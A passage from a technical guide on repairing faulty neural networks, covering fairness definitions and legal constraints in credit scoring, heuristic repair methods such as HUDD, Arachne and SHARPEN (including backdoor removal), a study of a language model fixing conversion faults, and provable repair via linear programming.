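The error rates are equal, but the approval rates are again 60% and 45%. When repayment rates differ between groups, a model can equalise both approval rates and error rates only if it approves people who would repay and people who wouldn't at the same rate, which makes it useless to the lender. The lender must choose which measure matters more. Error rates are also harder to estimate than approval rates, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

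Sun and colleagues use a third measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the groups' distributions of answers, and require it to stay below a tolerance. For each possible answer y, let A(y) and B(y) be the shares of the two groups that receive it. The divergence is

D = sum over y of A(y) · ln(A(y) / B(y))

For approval rates of 60% and 45%, it is

0.6 · ln(0.6/0.45) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.55) = 0.045

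The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. A lender can also calculate it over bands of scores, which helps if the score determines both approval and the interest rate. But the tolerance is hard to interpret. Approval rates of 10% and 7.5% also have a ratio of 0.75, but their divergence is only 0.004. With a tolerance of 0.01, the first pair would fail and the second would pass.

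### Equal treatment with unequal approval rates

A model can make the same decision for both applicants in every matched pair and still approve two groups at very different rates. Suppose a lender's model approves applicants who earn at least €2,500 a month and live in the north of a city, and doesn't use their group as an input.

| Applicants | Group A | Group B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2,500 or more, north | 60 | 45 | Approve |
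| €2,500 or more, south | 10 | 25 | Refuse |
| Under €2,500, north or south | 30 | 30 | Refuse |

Changing an applicant's group never changes the decision, so the model satisfies the exact definition of individual fairness. In each group, 70 of 100 applicants earn enough. But more of group B lives in the south, so the approval rates are 60% for group A and 45% for group B.

Without the postcode condition, the model would approve 70% of each group. The lender has no good reason to keep the condition unless postcode predicts default among people with the same income. If it does, the lender may be able to justify the gap, though disparate-impact law may require it to consider alternatives that burden group B less. If group B earned less on average, income would still produce a gap after the lender removed postcode, but income is much easier to justify as a measure of ability to repay.

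Conversely, a lender could equalise approval rates by requiring an income of €3,000 from group A and €2,500 from group B. Two people who earn €2,700 would then get different decisions because of their group, which is disparate treatment.

### Why fairness needs a limit on losses

A model that approves everyone satisfies individual fairness, because no two people get different decisions, and it also satisfies all three group measures. But it can lose the lender money. If each repaid loan earns €500, each default costs €5,000, and 80 of 100 borrowers repay, the lender makes €40,000 on those 80 and loses €100,000 on the other 20.

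Adding an accuracy requirement may not prevent this. German Credit contains 700 borrowers who repaid and 300 who didn't, so approving everyone is 70% accurate. The dataset comes with suggested costs of 5 for approving a bad borrower and 1 for refusing a good one. Approving everyone therefore costs 1,500, while refusing everyone costs 700 despite being only 30% accurate.

When Ma and colleagues applied four repair methods to a German Credit model to remove sex discrimination, accuracy fell from 72.7% to between 68.7% and 70.0%. Accuracy this close to 70% is not enough to show that the repaired models still distinguish good borrowers from bad ones.

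A limit on expected losses per loan is better, but a model that refused every applicant would satisfy that limit and every fairness measure. The specification therefore needs a minimum number of approvals, perhaps 98% of the number before the repair. If a scoring system uses age, US law also requires it to be statistically sound and requires the lender to revalidate it on the lender's own data.

Individual fairness also doesn't specify which decision a pair should get. If the model approves a man and refuses a woman with the same file, the constraint that Ma and colleagues use allows a repair to approve both or refuse both. A lender that doesn't want to achieve equality by refusing more applicants has to add a rule, for instance that the repaired model must still approve every applicant in the repair set whom the old model approved and who repaid.

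### Arrears, age and data errors

Approval must not become less likely when arrears fall. As with lactate in the clinical model, the property compares two files that are otherwise the same:

f(x′) ≥ f(x) whenever x′ differs from x only in having smaller arrears

Credit files often contain special codes that can make a monotonicity rule wrong. Suppose a column records the months since the last missed payment and uses 0 for people who have never missed one. A rule that more months must never lower the score would then allow the model to rank a perfect record below all others. The specification must treat the 0 code separately.

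Age gives US lenders a one-sided rule. A scoring system may use age if it doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them. Regulation B defines elderly as 62 or over and compares these applicants with the younger age group that the model favours most. With everything else fixed, the property is

f(x with age a) ≥ f(x with age b) for every a ≥ 62 and every adult age b < 62

A verifier can check this directly. Individual fairness for age is stricter because it requires the same decision at every age, whereas Regulation B lets lenders favour older applicants.

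Decisions should also be robust to small errors in the data. For example, applicants may round their monthly income to the nearest €50. The lender can limit how much this rounding changes the score, just as it limits differences between similar applicants. This limit won't help with a typo that turns €2,400 into €24,000, because a sensible model should score those two incomes differently. The lender needs a separate check on its inputs to catch such errors.

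### Keeping the stated reasons true

A repair can leave a refusal in place but change the reason for it. To find the principal reasons for a refusal, a lender can compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who scored at or just above the cut-off, which is one method that Regulation B's commentary accepts. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest short. The numbers below are invented.

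| Factor | Points lost before repair | Points lost after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Recent arrears | 30 | 12 |
| Short time in current job | 18 | 20 |
| High existing debt | 10 | 11 |

The applicant is refused both before and after the repair, but the main reason changes from arrears to a short time in the job. If the lender keeps using explanations calculated from the old model, its letters will give the wrong main reason, and the applicant may spend months fixing a problem that now matters less.

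In a neural network, the factors don't have separate points, so the lender needs another definition. One option is

loss from factor j = f(x with factor j set to a reference value) − f(x)

where the reference value is typical of people just above the cut-off. The requirement is that every factor in the letter has at least as large a loss as every factor left out. The lender should recalculate these losses for all refused applicants in its test data, including those whose decision the repair didn't change. The definition has a weakness when factors interact. If an applicant has both high debt and a short time in their job, fixing either one alone may barely raise the score, even though fixing both would lead to approval.

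### Using protected attributes during a repair

To measure group fairness, a lender must know or estimate which group each applicant belongs to. Outside mortgages, Regulation B generally prevents US lenders from asking applicants about their race, so lenders often estimate it from surnames and addresses. Unlike measurement, repair for group fairness uses these group labels to change the model's weights, even if the finished model never receives them as inputs.

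Regulation B allows lenders to collect some otherwise forbidden information to test their own compliance, but not to consider it when they evaluate creditworthiness. On a strict reading, a lender breaks this rule if it uses such information to repair a model, because the new weights affect every later evaluation. On a looser reading, the lender complies as long as the model evaluates each person only on permitted inputs. The wording of the commentary doesn't settle which reading is correct.

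The CFPB argues that the threat of disparate-impact claims pushes lenders to consider protected characteristics when designing policies, contrary to ECOA's purpose. It also raises constitutional concerns about the "balancing of race and other constitutionally suspect factors", as quoted in National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Its new commentary forbids neutral criteria that act as proxies if a lender designs or applies them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics. Because this covers "advantaging", someone in group A could argue that a lender broke the rule by repairing a model's weights to approve more of group B.

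Opponents of the rule replied that the CFPB had given no examples of lenders behaving this way. Some added that credit, unlike college admissions, has no fixed number of places, so approving more of one group needn't harm another. That argument is fair for lending in general but weaker for a repair with a fixed limit on total losses. A lender already at that limit may have to offset riskier approvals in one group by approving fewer applicants in another.

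There are commercial interests on both sides. Many of the rule's supporters were lenders and their trade associations. One plaintiff in the first lawsuit against the rule, SolasAI, develops software for reducing bias in credit models, according to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*. Even some supporters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep estimating applicants' demographic groups to check their own compliance, since other laws still require lenders to consider disparate impact.

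EU law separates the two uses more clearly. The AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. The Consumer Credit Directive prohibits using the same data to assess an individual borrower.

In the US, it is legally safer for a lender to use group labels only for measurement and to make changes it can justify without them. In the postcode example, the lender would first test whether postcode improves predictions among people with the same income. If it adds little, the lender can remove it for that reason and then measure the approval ratio again. Directly optimising the ratio, or the divergence that Sun and colleagues use, carries more legal risk.

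### What the fairness benchmarks measure

Research on fairness repair relies heavily on four public datasets. Ma and colleagues used all of them.

| Dataset | What it predicts | Records | Period | Protected attributes tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Whether a borrower is a good credit risk | 1,000 | 1973–1975 | Sex, age |
| Adult | Whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year | 48,842 | 1994 | Sex, race, age |
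| Bank Marketing | Whether a bank's client will open a term deposit | 45,211 | 2008–2010 | Age |
| Compas | Whether a criminal defendant will reoffend | 6,172 | 2013–2014 | Sex, race, age |

Only German Credit concerns lending. A lender may consider income, but predicting it from census records isn't a lending decision. Bank Marketing comes from a Portuguese bank's telephone sales campaign, in which clients were deciding whether to deposit money. For the relaxed property on this dataset, Ma and colleagues treat clients as similar if their values in the "duration" column differ by at most 1. That column records the length of the last sales call, which has nothing to do with whether someone can repay a loan.

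German Credit includes only borrowers who received loans, so it has no information about people whom the bank refused. It also has a far higher proportion of bad loans than the bank's actual lending did. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping compared the dataset with older German documentation and found many coding errors. The value that researchers had read as "female" also covers single men, and it applies to 310 of the 1,000 records. A repair meant to remove sex discrimination from a German Credit model may therefore be equalising decisions between groups defined by a mixture of sex and marital status.

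Researchers can use these datasets to test whether an algorithm satisfies a formula and to measure how much accuracy it loses. The datasets provide almost no evidence about how a repair would affect today's borrowers. Public US mortgage records are more relevant because they include real decisions along with applicants' race and sex. But they leave out credit scores, so two applicants who look the same in the records may have very different credit histories. A lender considering repair should test it on its own recent applications.

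## Changing weights by search and fine-tuning

After writing a requirement, a team can collect inputs on which the network violates it and change the weights until fewer of those inputs cause violations. This is heuristic repair, so only testing can show whether a fix carries over to other inputs.

### The procedure

Suppose a driving network misses 600 pedestrians in a collection of labelled images. Whichever method the team prefers, the work goes in this order:

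1. Collect the failures, along with a sample of inputs that the network handles correctly. The correct ones show what the repair must leave alone.
2. Group the failures by cause. Perhaps 350 of the images show people in dark coats, 150 show people half hidden by parked cars, and 100 have wrong labels. Someone has to correct those labels before the repair starts.
3. Split the images into a repair set, a validation set for comparing candidate repairs, and a test set that nobody touches until the end. All frames from one recording belong in the same set, because neighbouring frames are almost identical.
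4. Choose which weights to change.
5. Change them. Most methods make random choices, so the team should run them several times.
6. Stop when the network meets both conditions of the repair problem on the validation set. If time runs out first, keep the old model.

*An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* describes an industrial trial on 10,186 car images, divided into separate training, validation, repair and test sets, with ten runs for every setting. The network sorted cars into seven classes, but the failures targeted for repair, such as those on partly hidden cars, occurred across classes.

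Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation*, give a formula that helps with the decision to stop. Let q be the share of sampled inputs that the network got right before the repair, u the share of failures that the repair fixes, and v the share of successes that it breaks. The share of correct answers afterwards is

q(1 − v) + (1 − q)u

With q = 90%, u = 95% and v = 1%, this is 98.6%. The remaining 1.4% consists of 0.5 points of old errors and 0.9 points of new ones, so most of the remaining errors are new even though the repair broke only 1% of the previously successful cases.

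### Grouping failures with HUDD

Sorting 600 images by eye is slow, and people may group them by features unrelated to the error. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) introduced HUDD, which groups the images by what happened inside the network.

For each failing image, HUDD works backwards from the network's output to give each neuron a share of the responsibility for the error. The shares in a layer form a heatmap. Suppose a layer has three neurons and three failing images produce the heatmaps (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The straight-line distance between the first two is 0.14, and between the first and third it is 0.99. HUDD would group the first two images together because the same neuron has the largest share of responsibility for both errors. It starts with every image in its own group and repeatedly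 merges the closest groups.

Engineers then look at a few images from each group and name the condition the images share. They gather a large pool of new, unlabelled images, and HUDD picks out those whose heatmaps are close to one of the groups. The engineers label only these and add them to the training set for retraining. Without HUDD, they would label a random batch, most of which the network might already handle well.

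Looking at the groups may also lead to a remedy other than retraining. For example, *HUDD* (2022) says an extra camera at another angle could help with borderline images that no amount of training would settle. It also argues that retraining on observed errors lets engineers show that they took steps to improve safety, as ISO 21448 expects. Those steps are evidence of a sensible process, but the team still has to show that the new network misses fewer pedestrians.

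The grouping takes a lot of computation because HUDD compares every pair of failing images. For 600 images, it makes 179,700 comparisons, each across what may be thousands of neurons. HUDD's developers acknowledge this in *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022). In the later 16-method comparison, HUDD was among the best at raising accuracy, but in every test it also made the networks easier to fool with small malicious changes. The reason, You and colleagues suspect, is that it trains on too few failures. A driving team that uses HUDD should therefore recheck its brightness and pixel-change properties after retraining.

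### Arachne, CARE and I-REPAIR

HUDD's last step is retraining, which can change every weight. Three other methods use fault localisation to select a few weights to change and leave the rest alone.

*Arachne* (2019) begins with the gradient of the network's error, which measures how much the error changes when a weight moves slightly. It looks for weights that matter a lot on failing inputs and little on successful ones. It then searches for better values by particle swarm optimisation. Each particle is one complete set of values for the chosen weights. As *NeuRecover* (2022) explains, a fitness function scores each particle by how many failures it corrects. In every round, each particle moves according to

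new velocity = old velocity + r₁φ(own best − position) + r₂φ(swarm's best − position)

where r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1 and φ is a constant. If a weight is now 0.5, the particle's own best value was 0.6 and the swarm's best is 0.9, the weight drifts upwards. Later descriptions of Arachne replace the swarm with differential evolution, which creates each new candidate by adding the difference between two candidates to a third.

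NeuRecover compares the final network with earlier versions from training, so it only works if those versions were saved. If an earlier version recognised a pedestrian that the final one misses, the weights that changed in between are good candidates for repair.

CARE, from *Causality-based Neural Network Repair* (2022), looks for neurons that cause the violation. It sets a neuron's output to different values, runs the rest of the network, and measures how the violation changes. If a network misses 30% of pedestrians at dusk when a neuron's output is set to 0 and 70% when it is set to 5, that neuron has a large effect. Another neuron might respond to darkness and be just as active on the same images, yet changing its output might have no effect on the misses. CARE adjusts the weights of the neurons with the largest effects, again with a particle swarm. It needs only a measure of the violation,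 so it can also be used to repair unfairness.

I-REPAIR suits teams with little data. It ranks weights by the ratio of their gradient on failures to their gradient on successes. A weight with gradients of 0.6 on failures and 0.1 on successes has a ratio of 6, so it ranks above a weight with 0.9 on both, which has a ratio of 1. Changing the second weight would correct failures faster, but it would disturb successes just as much. I-REPAIR then trains only the selected weights by ordinary gradient steps.

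The table shows the results when You and colleagues ran all three on the same image classifier, which got 689 of 5,000 test images wrong. The counts are calculated from their average percentages.

| Method | Old errors fixed | New errors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arachne | 37 | 38 | 19 minutes |
| CARE | 8 | 18 | 20 minutes |
| I-REPAIR | 135 | 368 | 36 minutes |

None of the repair methods left the classifier with fewer errors than before. I-REPAIR fixed the most, but for every image it fixed, it caused almost three others to be misclassified. Repair gets harder as networks grow. On a much larger network with 1,000 classes, Arachne corrected about 0.3% of the errors, and I-REPAIR took six days. Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025) also criticise Arachne in *DeepProv* for performing poorly when it has many weights to search and for fixing only narrow kinds of error.

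Liang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that small, local changes generally outperform retraining. In the comparison, retraining generally gave higher accuracy and fixed more errors, although local changes caused slightly fewer new errors on average. Arachne, CARE and I-REPAIR remain useful mainly for their ideas about where to look for a fault.

### Repairing each kind of driving error separately

All three methods can introduce a dangerous error while fixing a harmless one. Giving worse errors larger penalties, such as the 100 and 1 in the driving example, can reduce this problem. DistrRep goes further by handling different errors separately.

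It first sorts the failures by type, such as "pedestrian labelled as background" or "van labelled as car". For each type, it runs fault localisation and then a search to produce a patch for that type alone. It then merges the patches, giving more influence to those that correct riskier errors.

The merging is the delicate part because two patches may change the same weight. Suppose the pedestrian patch moves a weight from 0.5 to 0.9 and the van patch moves it to 0.3. One simple way to combine them is an average weighted by risk. With weights of 100 and 1, the result is

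(100 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.3) / 101 = 0.894

which almost exactly follows the pedestrian patch. But patches can interfere even if they change different weights. Imagine that the network reports a pedestrian when a score exceeds 1, and that an empty road scores 0. If each of two patches raises this score by 0.6, either is harmless alone, but together they produce a false pedestrian. The searches tested the patches separately, so the team has to test the merged network from scratch.

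DistrRep's original evaluation used only BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes. This is closer to real use than most repair experiments, but You and colleagues point out that few other repair studies use the dataset, which makes comparison difficult. They tested DistrRep on three general image collections, giving priority to vehicle classes. It introduced errors on 0.75% to 2.97% of test images, and its effect on overall accuracy was among the worst of the 16 methods.

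That result is a reason for caution, but it is a poor test of DistrRep's purpose. Accuracy counts a missed pedestrian and a mislabelled van equally, so a repair could lower accuracy even if it sensibly accepted more mislabelled vans to miss fewer pedestrians. A driving team would learn more by comparing the number of errors of each type before and after the repair. DistrRep also needs classes that differ in importance, so You and colleagues couldn't apply it to handwritten digits.

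### SHARPEN

SHARPEN (Sun et al., 2026) ranks layers first, then the neurons within the worst layers. It uses Shapley values, a way of dividing credit among the members of a team.

Suppose two neurons, A and B, push up the score of a wrong class. The score is 0 with both switched off, 4 with only A on, 0 with only B on, and 10 with both on. Switching A on adds 4 if it comes first and 10 if it comes after B. A's Shapley value is the average, 7, and B's is 3. With thousands of neurons there are far too many orders to try, so SHARPEN uses an approximation called Deep SHAP, which needs one backward pass through the network.

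In Sun and colleagues' worked example, SHARPEN does this for a faulty network and for a clean version of it. A neuron's suspicion score is

|Shapley value in the faulty network − Shapley value in the clean network|

and a layer's score is the average over its neurons. In one test, the repair worked best with 20 neurons per layer. Choosing fewer left out important ones, and choosing more made the search harder.

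The search uses CMA-ES, which needs no gradients. It draws a batch of random changes to the selected weights, scores the resulting networks, and moves the centre of the next batch towards the best ones. It also learns which weights should change together. The score it minimises is a weighted sum of the remaining violation, the lost accuracy, the distance of the neurons' activity from normal, and the size of the change.

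Sun and colleagues tested SHARPEN on backdoors, adversarial attacks and unfairness. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as a small square in the corner of an image, that makes the network give an answer chosen by an attacker. The adversarial tests used images with tiny changes that make the network give wrong answers. The fairness tests used income and credit data. In the table, the first number is the share of the original violation that the repair removed, and the second is the change in accuracy.

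| Task | SHARPEN | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors, small photographs | 98.7%, −0.95% | APRNN: 96.9%, −3.8% |
| Backdoors, traffic signs | 99.97%, +4.7% | CARE: 94.4%, −4.3% |
| Backdoors, larger photographs | 91.9%, −5.3% | APRNN: 83.6%, −0.5% |
| Adversarial changes, small photographs | 95.0%, −0.7% | CARE: 90.1%, −2.1% |
| Adversarial changes, traffic signs | 99.8%, −0.4% | CARE: 96.2%, −2.0% |
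| Unfairness, average of five tests | 78.1%, −1.8% | IDNN: 68.4%, −4.0% |

APRNN provides guarantees, and IDNN freezes the outputs of faulty neurons. SHARPEN was much faster than CARE on the larger photographs, taking about three minutes. CARE took 11 hours and removed less than 2% of the backdoor's effect.

Sun and colleagues rank methods by adding the violation removed to the change in accuracy, so the ranking treats one percent of each as equally valuable. On one backdoor in the larger photographs, SHARPEN lowered accuracy by 11.3% and still scored higher than APRNN, which lowered it by 0.12%. Few hospitals or car makers would accept that trade. The comparison also includes an impossible figure for a method called INNER, a reported 19.9% gain in accuracy on a traffic-sign network that started at 86.9%, which would take it above 100%. This figure gave INNER the best average of SHARPEN's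 rivals on traffic signs, so the table uses CARE instead.

The adversarial test images came from attacks on the original network. A real attacker would compute new image changes to fool the repaired network, and the results don't include such an attack. They show that SHARPEN can fix known vulnerabilities, but not that it makes a network robust.

The fairness results need the most care. Unfairness between men and women in the credit model fell by 74%, from 0.059 to about 0.015. If these numbers are the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Sun and colleagues define, the change is like raising one sex's approval rate from 43% to 51% while the other's stays at 60%. But they also describe the task as individual fairness, which is a different requirement. The unrepaired credit model was 98% accurate, whereas the German Credit model that Ma and colleagues repaired scored 72.7%. Such high accuracy suggests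 that the network was tested on data it was trained on, so it may be less accurate on new applicants.

### When a developer has a clean model

Sun and colleagues created the backdoors themselves, so they had a clean version of each network. They trained each network normally for 100 passes through the data, which produced the clean version, then trained it for ten more passes with backdoored images added.

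If an update introduces a fault and the company still has the previous version, its simplest option is to go back to that version. Repair makes sense only if the update also brought improvements worth keeping or fixed a fault in the old version.

A hospital that buys a model with a backdoor already in it has no clean copy. A lender whose model learned an unfair pattern from its first loan records has none either, because there was never a fair version. Sun and colleagues also describe SHARPEN more generally as a contrast between failing and normal inputs, which would need only one network. But their scoring formulas use two, and they don't explain what serves as the clean network in the fairness tests.

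Choosing the right neurons matters more for some faults than for others. When Sun and colleagues ran the same search on random neurons, it removed 0.5% of a backdoor's effect, compared with 99% for the neurons selected with SHARPEN. For racial unfairness in the income data, searching random neurons still reduced the unfairness by 36%, compared with 91%. A backdoor apparently depends on a few neurons, while a bias in the training data can spread through much of the network. For a lender without a clean model, locating the fault imperfectly is therefore less of a problem when repairing such a bias than when removing a backdoor.

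### Language models that edit weights

A network can also go wrong after training, when engineers move it into a new system. Li and colleagues planted such faults in four vision models that classify images, label every pixel or detect objects. Some faults altered the incoming image, for example by rotating it. Others damaged the stored weights, for example by flipping filters or swapping two blocks of the network. A third kind scrambled the outputs, for example by changing the order of a box's coordinates.

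They gave each model to Claude Opus 5.5, the language model from the clinical audit study. It could read the weights and run the model up to 50 times on a limited number of images, but it had no original copy and could not use gradients. In most tests, it didn't know whether anything was wrong. Li and colleagues measured success by

recovery = (score after the edit − faulty score) / (original score − faulty score)

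and counted a model as repaired if recovery was at least 0.8. If a fault lowers a score from 78 to 50 and the edit brings it back to 75, recovery is 25/28, or 0.89.

| Task | Repaired | Faulty models judged healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, told that a fault exists | 41 of 42 | 1 |
| Classification, not told | 26 of 48 | 8 |
| Labelling every pixel | 49 of 57 | 0 |
| Object detection | 7 of 15 | 3 |

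The difference between the tasks comes mostly from what the models store. Some networks keep the average and spread of each layer's values from training. The language model compared these statistics with the values on new images to look for the first layer where they stopped matching. All 12 missed faults were in models without usable statistics. When Li and colleagues supplied them for one such model, the language model repaired 8 of 12 faulty versions and missed none, compared with 4 repaired and 4 missed without them.

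The object detector is the closest of the four to a driving system, and it had the worst repair results. The language model fixed all six faults in the outputs but none of the three detectors with flipped filters. It classified two of those three as healthy, although they scored 5 and 9 points below the intact model's 38.

It left all 21 healthy models alone, which is encouraging, but 21 successes are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 13%, by the same calculation as for a sensitivity floor. Fine-tuning was clearly more dangerous. Fine-tuning all the weights of healthy classifiers on the available labelled images lowered accuracy by between 1.9 and 13 points.

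Li and colleagues also tested whether these repairs need a language model. After the main experiments, they wrote a script that tries a list of known faults and keeps any correction that raises the score. On pixel labelling and object detection, the script repaired 30 of 48 models and the language model repaired 33. On five new fault types, the language model repaired all 15 models and the script repaired 4. They had chosen those faults because the script didn't cover them, so the second comparison shows only that the language model can repair faults that aren't on the script's list.

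Their most useful advice for companies is to compare the faulty model with the original, if a copy exists, because this reveals most conversion faults directly. A car maker that installs its own network will nearly always have the original, but a hospital using a supplier's software may not. With or without the original, the method restores a network to its earlier state, so it would not help with a pedestrian in a dark coat whom the original network also missed.

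### Choosing a method

| Failure | Method to try first | What it needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driving detector misses people in a rare condition | HUDD's grouping, then retraining | A large pool of new images | Less resistance to small image changes |
| A driving classifier makes errors of very different cost | Separate patches, as in DistrRep | Agreed risk levels for each error type | Patches that interfere when merged |
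| A model worked before installation and fails afterwards | Comparison with the original, then a script | A copy of the original | Small faults that look like chance |
| A clinical model fails on a few known cases and the training data are unavailable | Focused tuning, as in I-REPAIR, with a strict limit on new errors | Separate local cases for repair, validation and testing | More new errors than fixes |
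| A small credit model treats groups unequally | Retraining without the unjustified variable | Recent loan records with outcomes | Fewer approvals for everyone |

For the credit model, retraining is a better first choice than a search such as SHARPEN's, because retraining takes little compute and the search uses group labels to change the weights, which carries legal risk in the United States. A lender that needs identical decisions for matched applicants can often use a method with guarantees, because the network is often small enough. For the clinical model, given I-REPAIR's record, the hospital should expect to reject the result and instead change the threshold or refer cases to a doctor.

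A failed run can be hard to spot because the method may appear to have met its target. If failures disappear from the repair set but not the validation set, the network has memorised the examples. If the number of failures doesn't change in either set, the method probably changed the wrong weights, or the fault lies outside the network. Large differences between runs are another warning sign, because a single good run may be luck. Arachne, for example, fixed an average of 5.4% of the classifier's errors over three runs, with a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points.

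The most misleading failure is a repair that removes the fault but ruins the rest of the network's behavior. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a method called AI-Lancet removed 100% of one backdoor's effect and lowered accuracy by 72%. The network stopped responding to the trigger because it could no longer do much correctly. Counting how often the repaired network gives each answer is a quick way to catch this. If a credit model suddenly refuses 95% of applicants, or a detector reports almost no pedestrians, the team should reject the repair, return to the original weights and check whether it grouped the failures correctly.

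## Repairing with a proof

Most provable repair methods turn the repair into a problem that a standard solver can handle. This is easiest when only the last layer changes.

### Why the last layer is a linear program

In the last layer of most classifiers, each class's score is a weighted sum of features, which are the numbers that the previous layer passes on. Take a small version of the dusk example, with two classes and two features. The picture of the pedestrian reaches the last layer as the features (2, 1), and the scores are

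pedestrian = 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2

background = 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.5

The team wants "pedestrian" to win by at least 0.1. The earlier layers don't change, so the features stay at (2, 1) and the only unknowns are the changes to the four weights. Let p₁ and p₂ be the changes to the pedestrian weights, and b₁ and b₂ the changes to the background weights. The difference between the scores has to rise from −0.3 to 0.1, so the requirement is

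2(p₁ − b₁) + (p₂ − b₂) ≥ 0.4

This is a linear inequality, because only known numbers multiply the unknowns. A linear program minimises a linear quantity subject to a list of such inequalities, and good solvers can handle very long lists. Suppose we minimise the largest change to any weight. If every weight moves by m in the helpful direction, the left side is 6m, so m is about 0.067 and the scores become 1.4 and 1.3.

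Now take a picture of an empty road with features (1, 3). The old network scored it 1.1 for pedestrian and 1.5 for background. The repaired network scores it 1.37 and 1.23, so it reports a pedestrian who isn't there. Nobody had listed this picture, so the solver had no reason to protect it. Requiring "background" to win here by 0.1 adds a second inequality:

(p₁ − b₁) + 3(p₂ − b₂) ≤ 0.3

The solver then raises the pedestrian weights by 0.09 on the first feature and 0.02 on the second, and lowers the background weights by the same amounts. The pedestrian picture now scores 1.40 for pedestrian and 1.30 for background, and the empty road scores 1.25 for pedestrian and 1.35 for background, so both are classified correctly.

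The result also depends on how the team measures the size of a change. If the solver minimises the sum of the four changes instead of the largest one, it changes only the weights on the first feature, by 0.2 in total. The empty road then happens to stay "background" even if the team hasn't listed it as an input that must not change. Listing such inputs is safer than relying on chance.

A guarantee over a finite list of inputs adds little, since anyone can run the repaired network on the list and check the answers. The solver is more useful for finding the smallest change and for proving when no change to this layer will work.

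### PRDNN: repairing any one layer

Earlier layers are harder to repair because their weights also determine which ReLUs are on. In the toy network introduced at the start, doubling the weight inside the second ReLU made it switch on at 0.5 instead of 1, which changed outputs that should have stayed the same.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's tool, PRDNN, avoids this by keeping two copies of the weights. The first copy never changes and determines which ReLUs are on for each input. The second copy computes the output with the same ReLUs on, and the repair changes only this copy. If only the second copy has the doubled weight, the toy network's second ReLU still switches on at 1. The output at 1.5 rises to 0.5 as before, but the output at 0.75 stays at −0.75.

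With the on-off decisions fixed, the output depends linearly on the weights of any one layer in the second copy, so the repair is again a linear program. The toy network's pointwise specification required an output between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. If u and v are the changes to the weights on x in the first and second ReLU, the outputs are

N(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5u

N(1.5) = −1 − 1.5u + 1.5v

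The smallest total change is u = 0.6 and v = 1.13, which gives −0.8 and −0.2.

The same trick lets PRDNN repair whole regions. PRDNN never moves the borders between the network's linear pieces, so it only has to check the corners of each piece, much as a verifier does for the brightness property. For the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, the corners are 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

PRDNN has to check x = 1 from both sides because the repaired pieces may no longer meet there. In the pointwise repair above, the output jumps at x = 1 from −1.6 to about −0.47, whereas the output of an ordinary ReLU network is continuous. Some controllers, such as the one for the ankle prosthesis, have a limit on how fast their output may change. A repair that enforces another safety rule could break this limit by introducing a jump.

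PRDNN guarantees that the repaired network meets the specification with the smallest possible change to the chosen layer. If it finds no solution, no change of this kind to that layer would meet the specification. For listed points, the guarantee holds with almost any activation function, but for regions it requires one made of straight-line pieces, such as ReLU.

The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of corners, which grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. In practice, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired lines and flat slices. Their 100 lines of increasing fog produced 16,024 points to check. Repairing the second layer of the digit classifier took 11 minutes and raised accuracy on foggy test images from 19.5% to 62.4%, but lowered accuracy on clean ones by 2.4 percentage points. Repairing the third layer took 18 seconds and raised accuracy on foggy images to 65.5%, but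 lowered it on clean ones by 5.9 points.

They also tried PRDNN on a nine-class version of SqueezeNet, using 752 photographs of a kind that image classifiers often get wrong. The tool found a repair in seven of the ten layers it tried, proved that none existed in two, and ran out of time on the other. The best repair lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 13.4 and 15.4 for two versions of fine-tuning.

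### REASSURE and APRNN

REASSURE, a 2022 method by Fu and Li, repairs a network without changing its existing weights. For each failing input, it finds the linear piece that contains the input and adds a small patch network to correct the output there. A second added network turns the patch off outside that piece. The guarantee covers the whole piece, and the network's behaviour elsewhere barely changes.

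This is attractive when a team wants to fix one known failure and change nothing else. But a picture taken a moment later may fall in a different piece, where the patch doesn't apply and the network still misses the pedestrian. The network also grows with every failure repaired, and finding the pieces is slow.

APRNN, which Tao and colleagues published in 2023, returns a network with the original architecture, so existing software can run it without a second copy or added patches. To repair a region, it forces each ReLU to be either on at all the region's corners or off at all of them. The network is then linear across the region, so if the constraint holds at the corners, it holds everywhere in the region.

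APRNN needed the 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory mentioned earlier because a box with 16 dimensions has 65,536 corners. According to Ma and colleagues, the linear program for such a box had more than a billion coefficients. APRNN also forces the whole region into a single on-off pattern. This rules out many good repairs, so a repair with a different pattern may exist even when APRNN finds no solution. In Ma and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits with 16-dimensional boxes, APRNN's repairs lowered accuracy by as much as 20 percentage points.

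### Alternating verification and repair

A team can avoid listing every corner by letting a verifier choose the inputs to repair:

1. The verifier tries to prove that the requirement holds throughout the region.
2. If it succeeds, the loop ends and the team has its proof.
3. If it finds a counterexample, the repair tool corrects that input and all the earlier counterexamples together.
4. The verifier checks the new network.

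The loop may never end. Suppose a network outputs w − x, where w is the only number that the repair tool may change. It starts at 0, and the output must be at least 0 for every x from 0 to 1. Setting w to 1 would meet this requirement. But suppose the verifier always returns the counterexample halfway between w and 1, and the tool makes the smallest change that corrects it. Then w becomes 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, without ever reaching 1.

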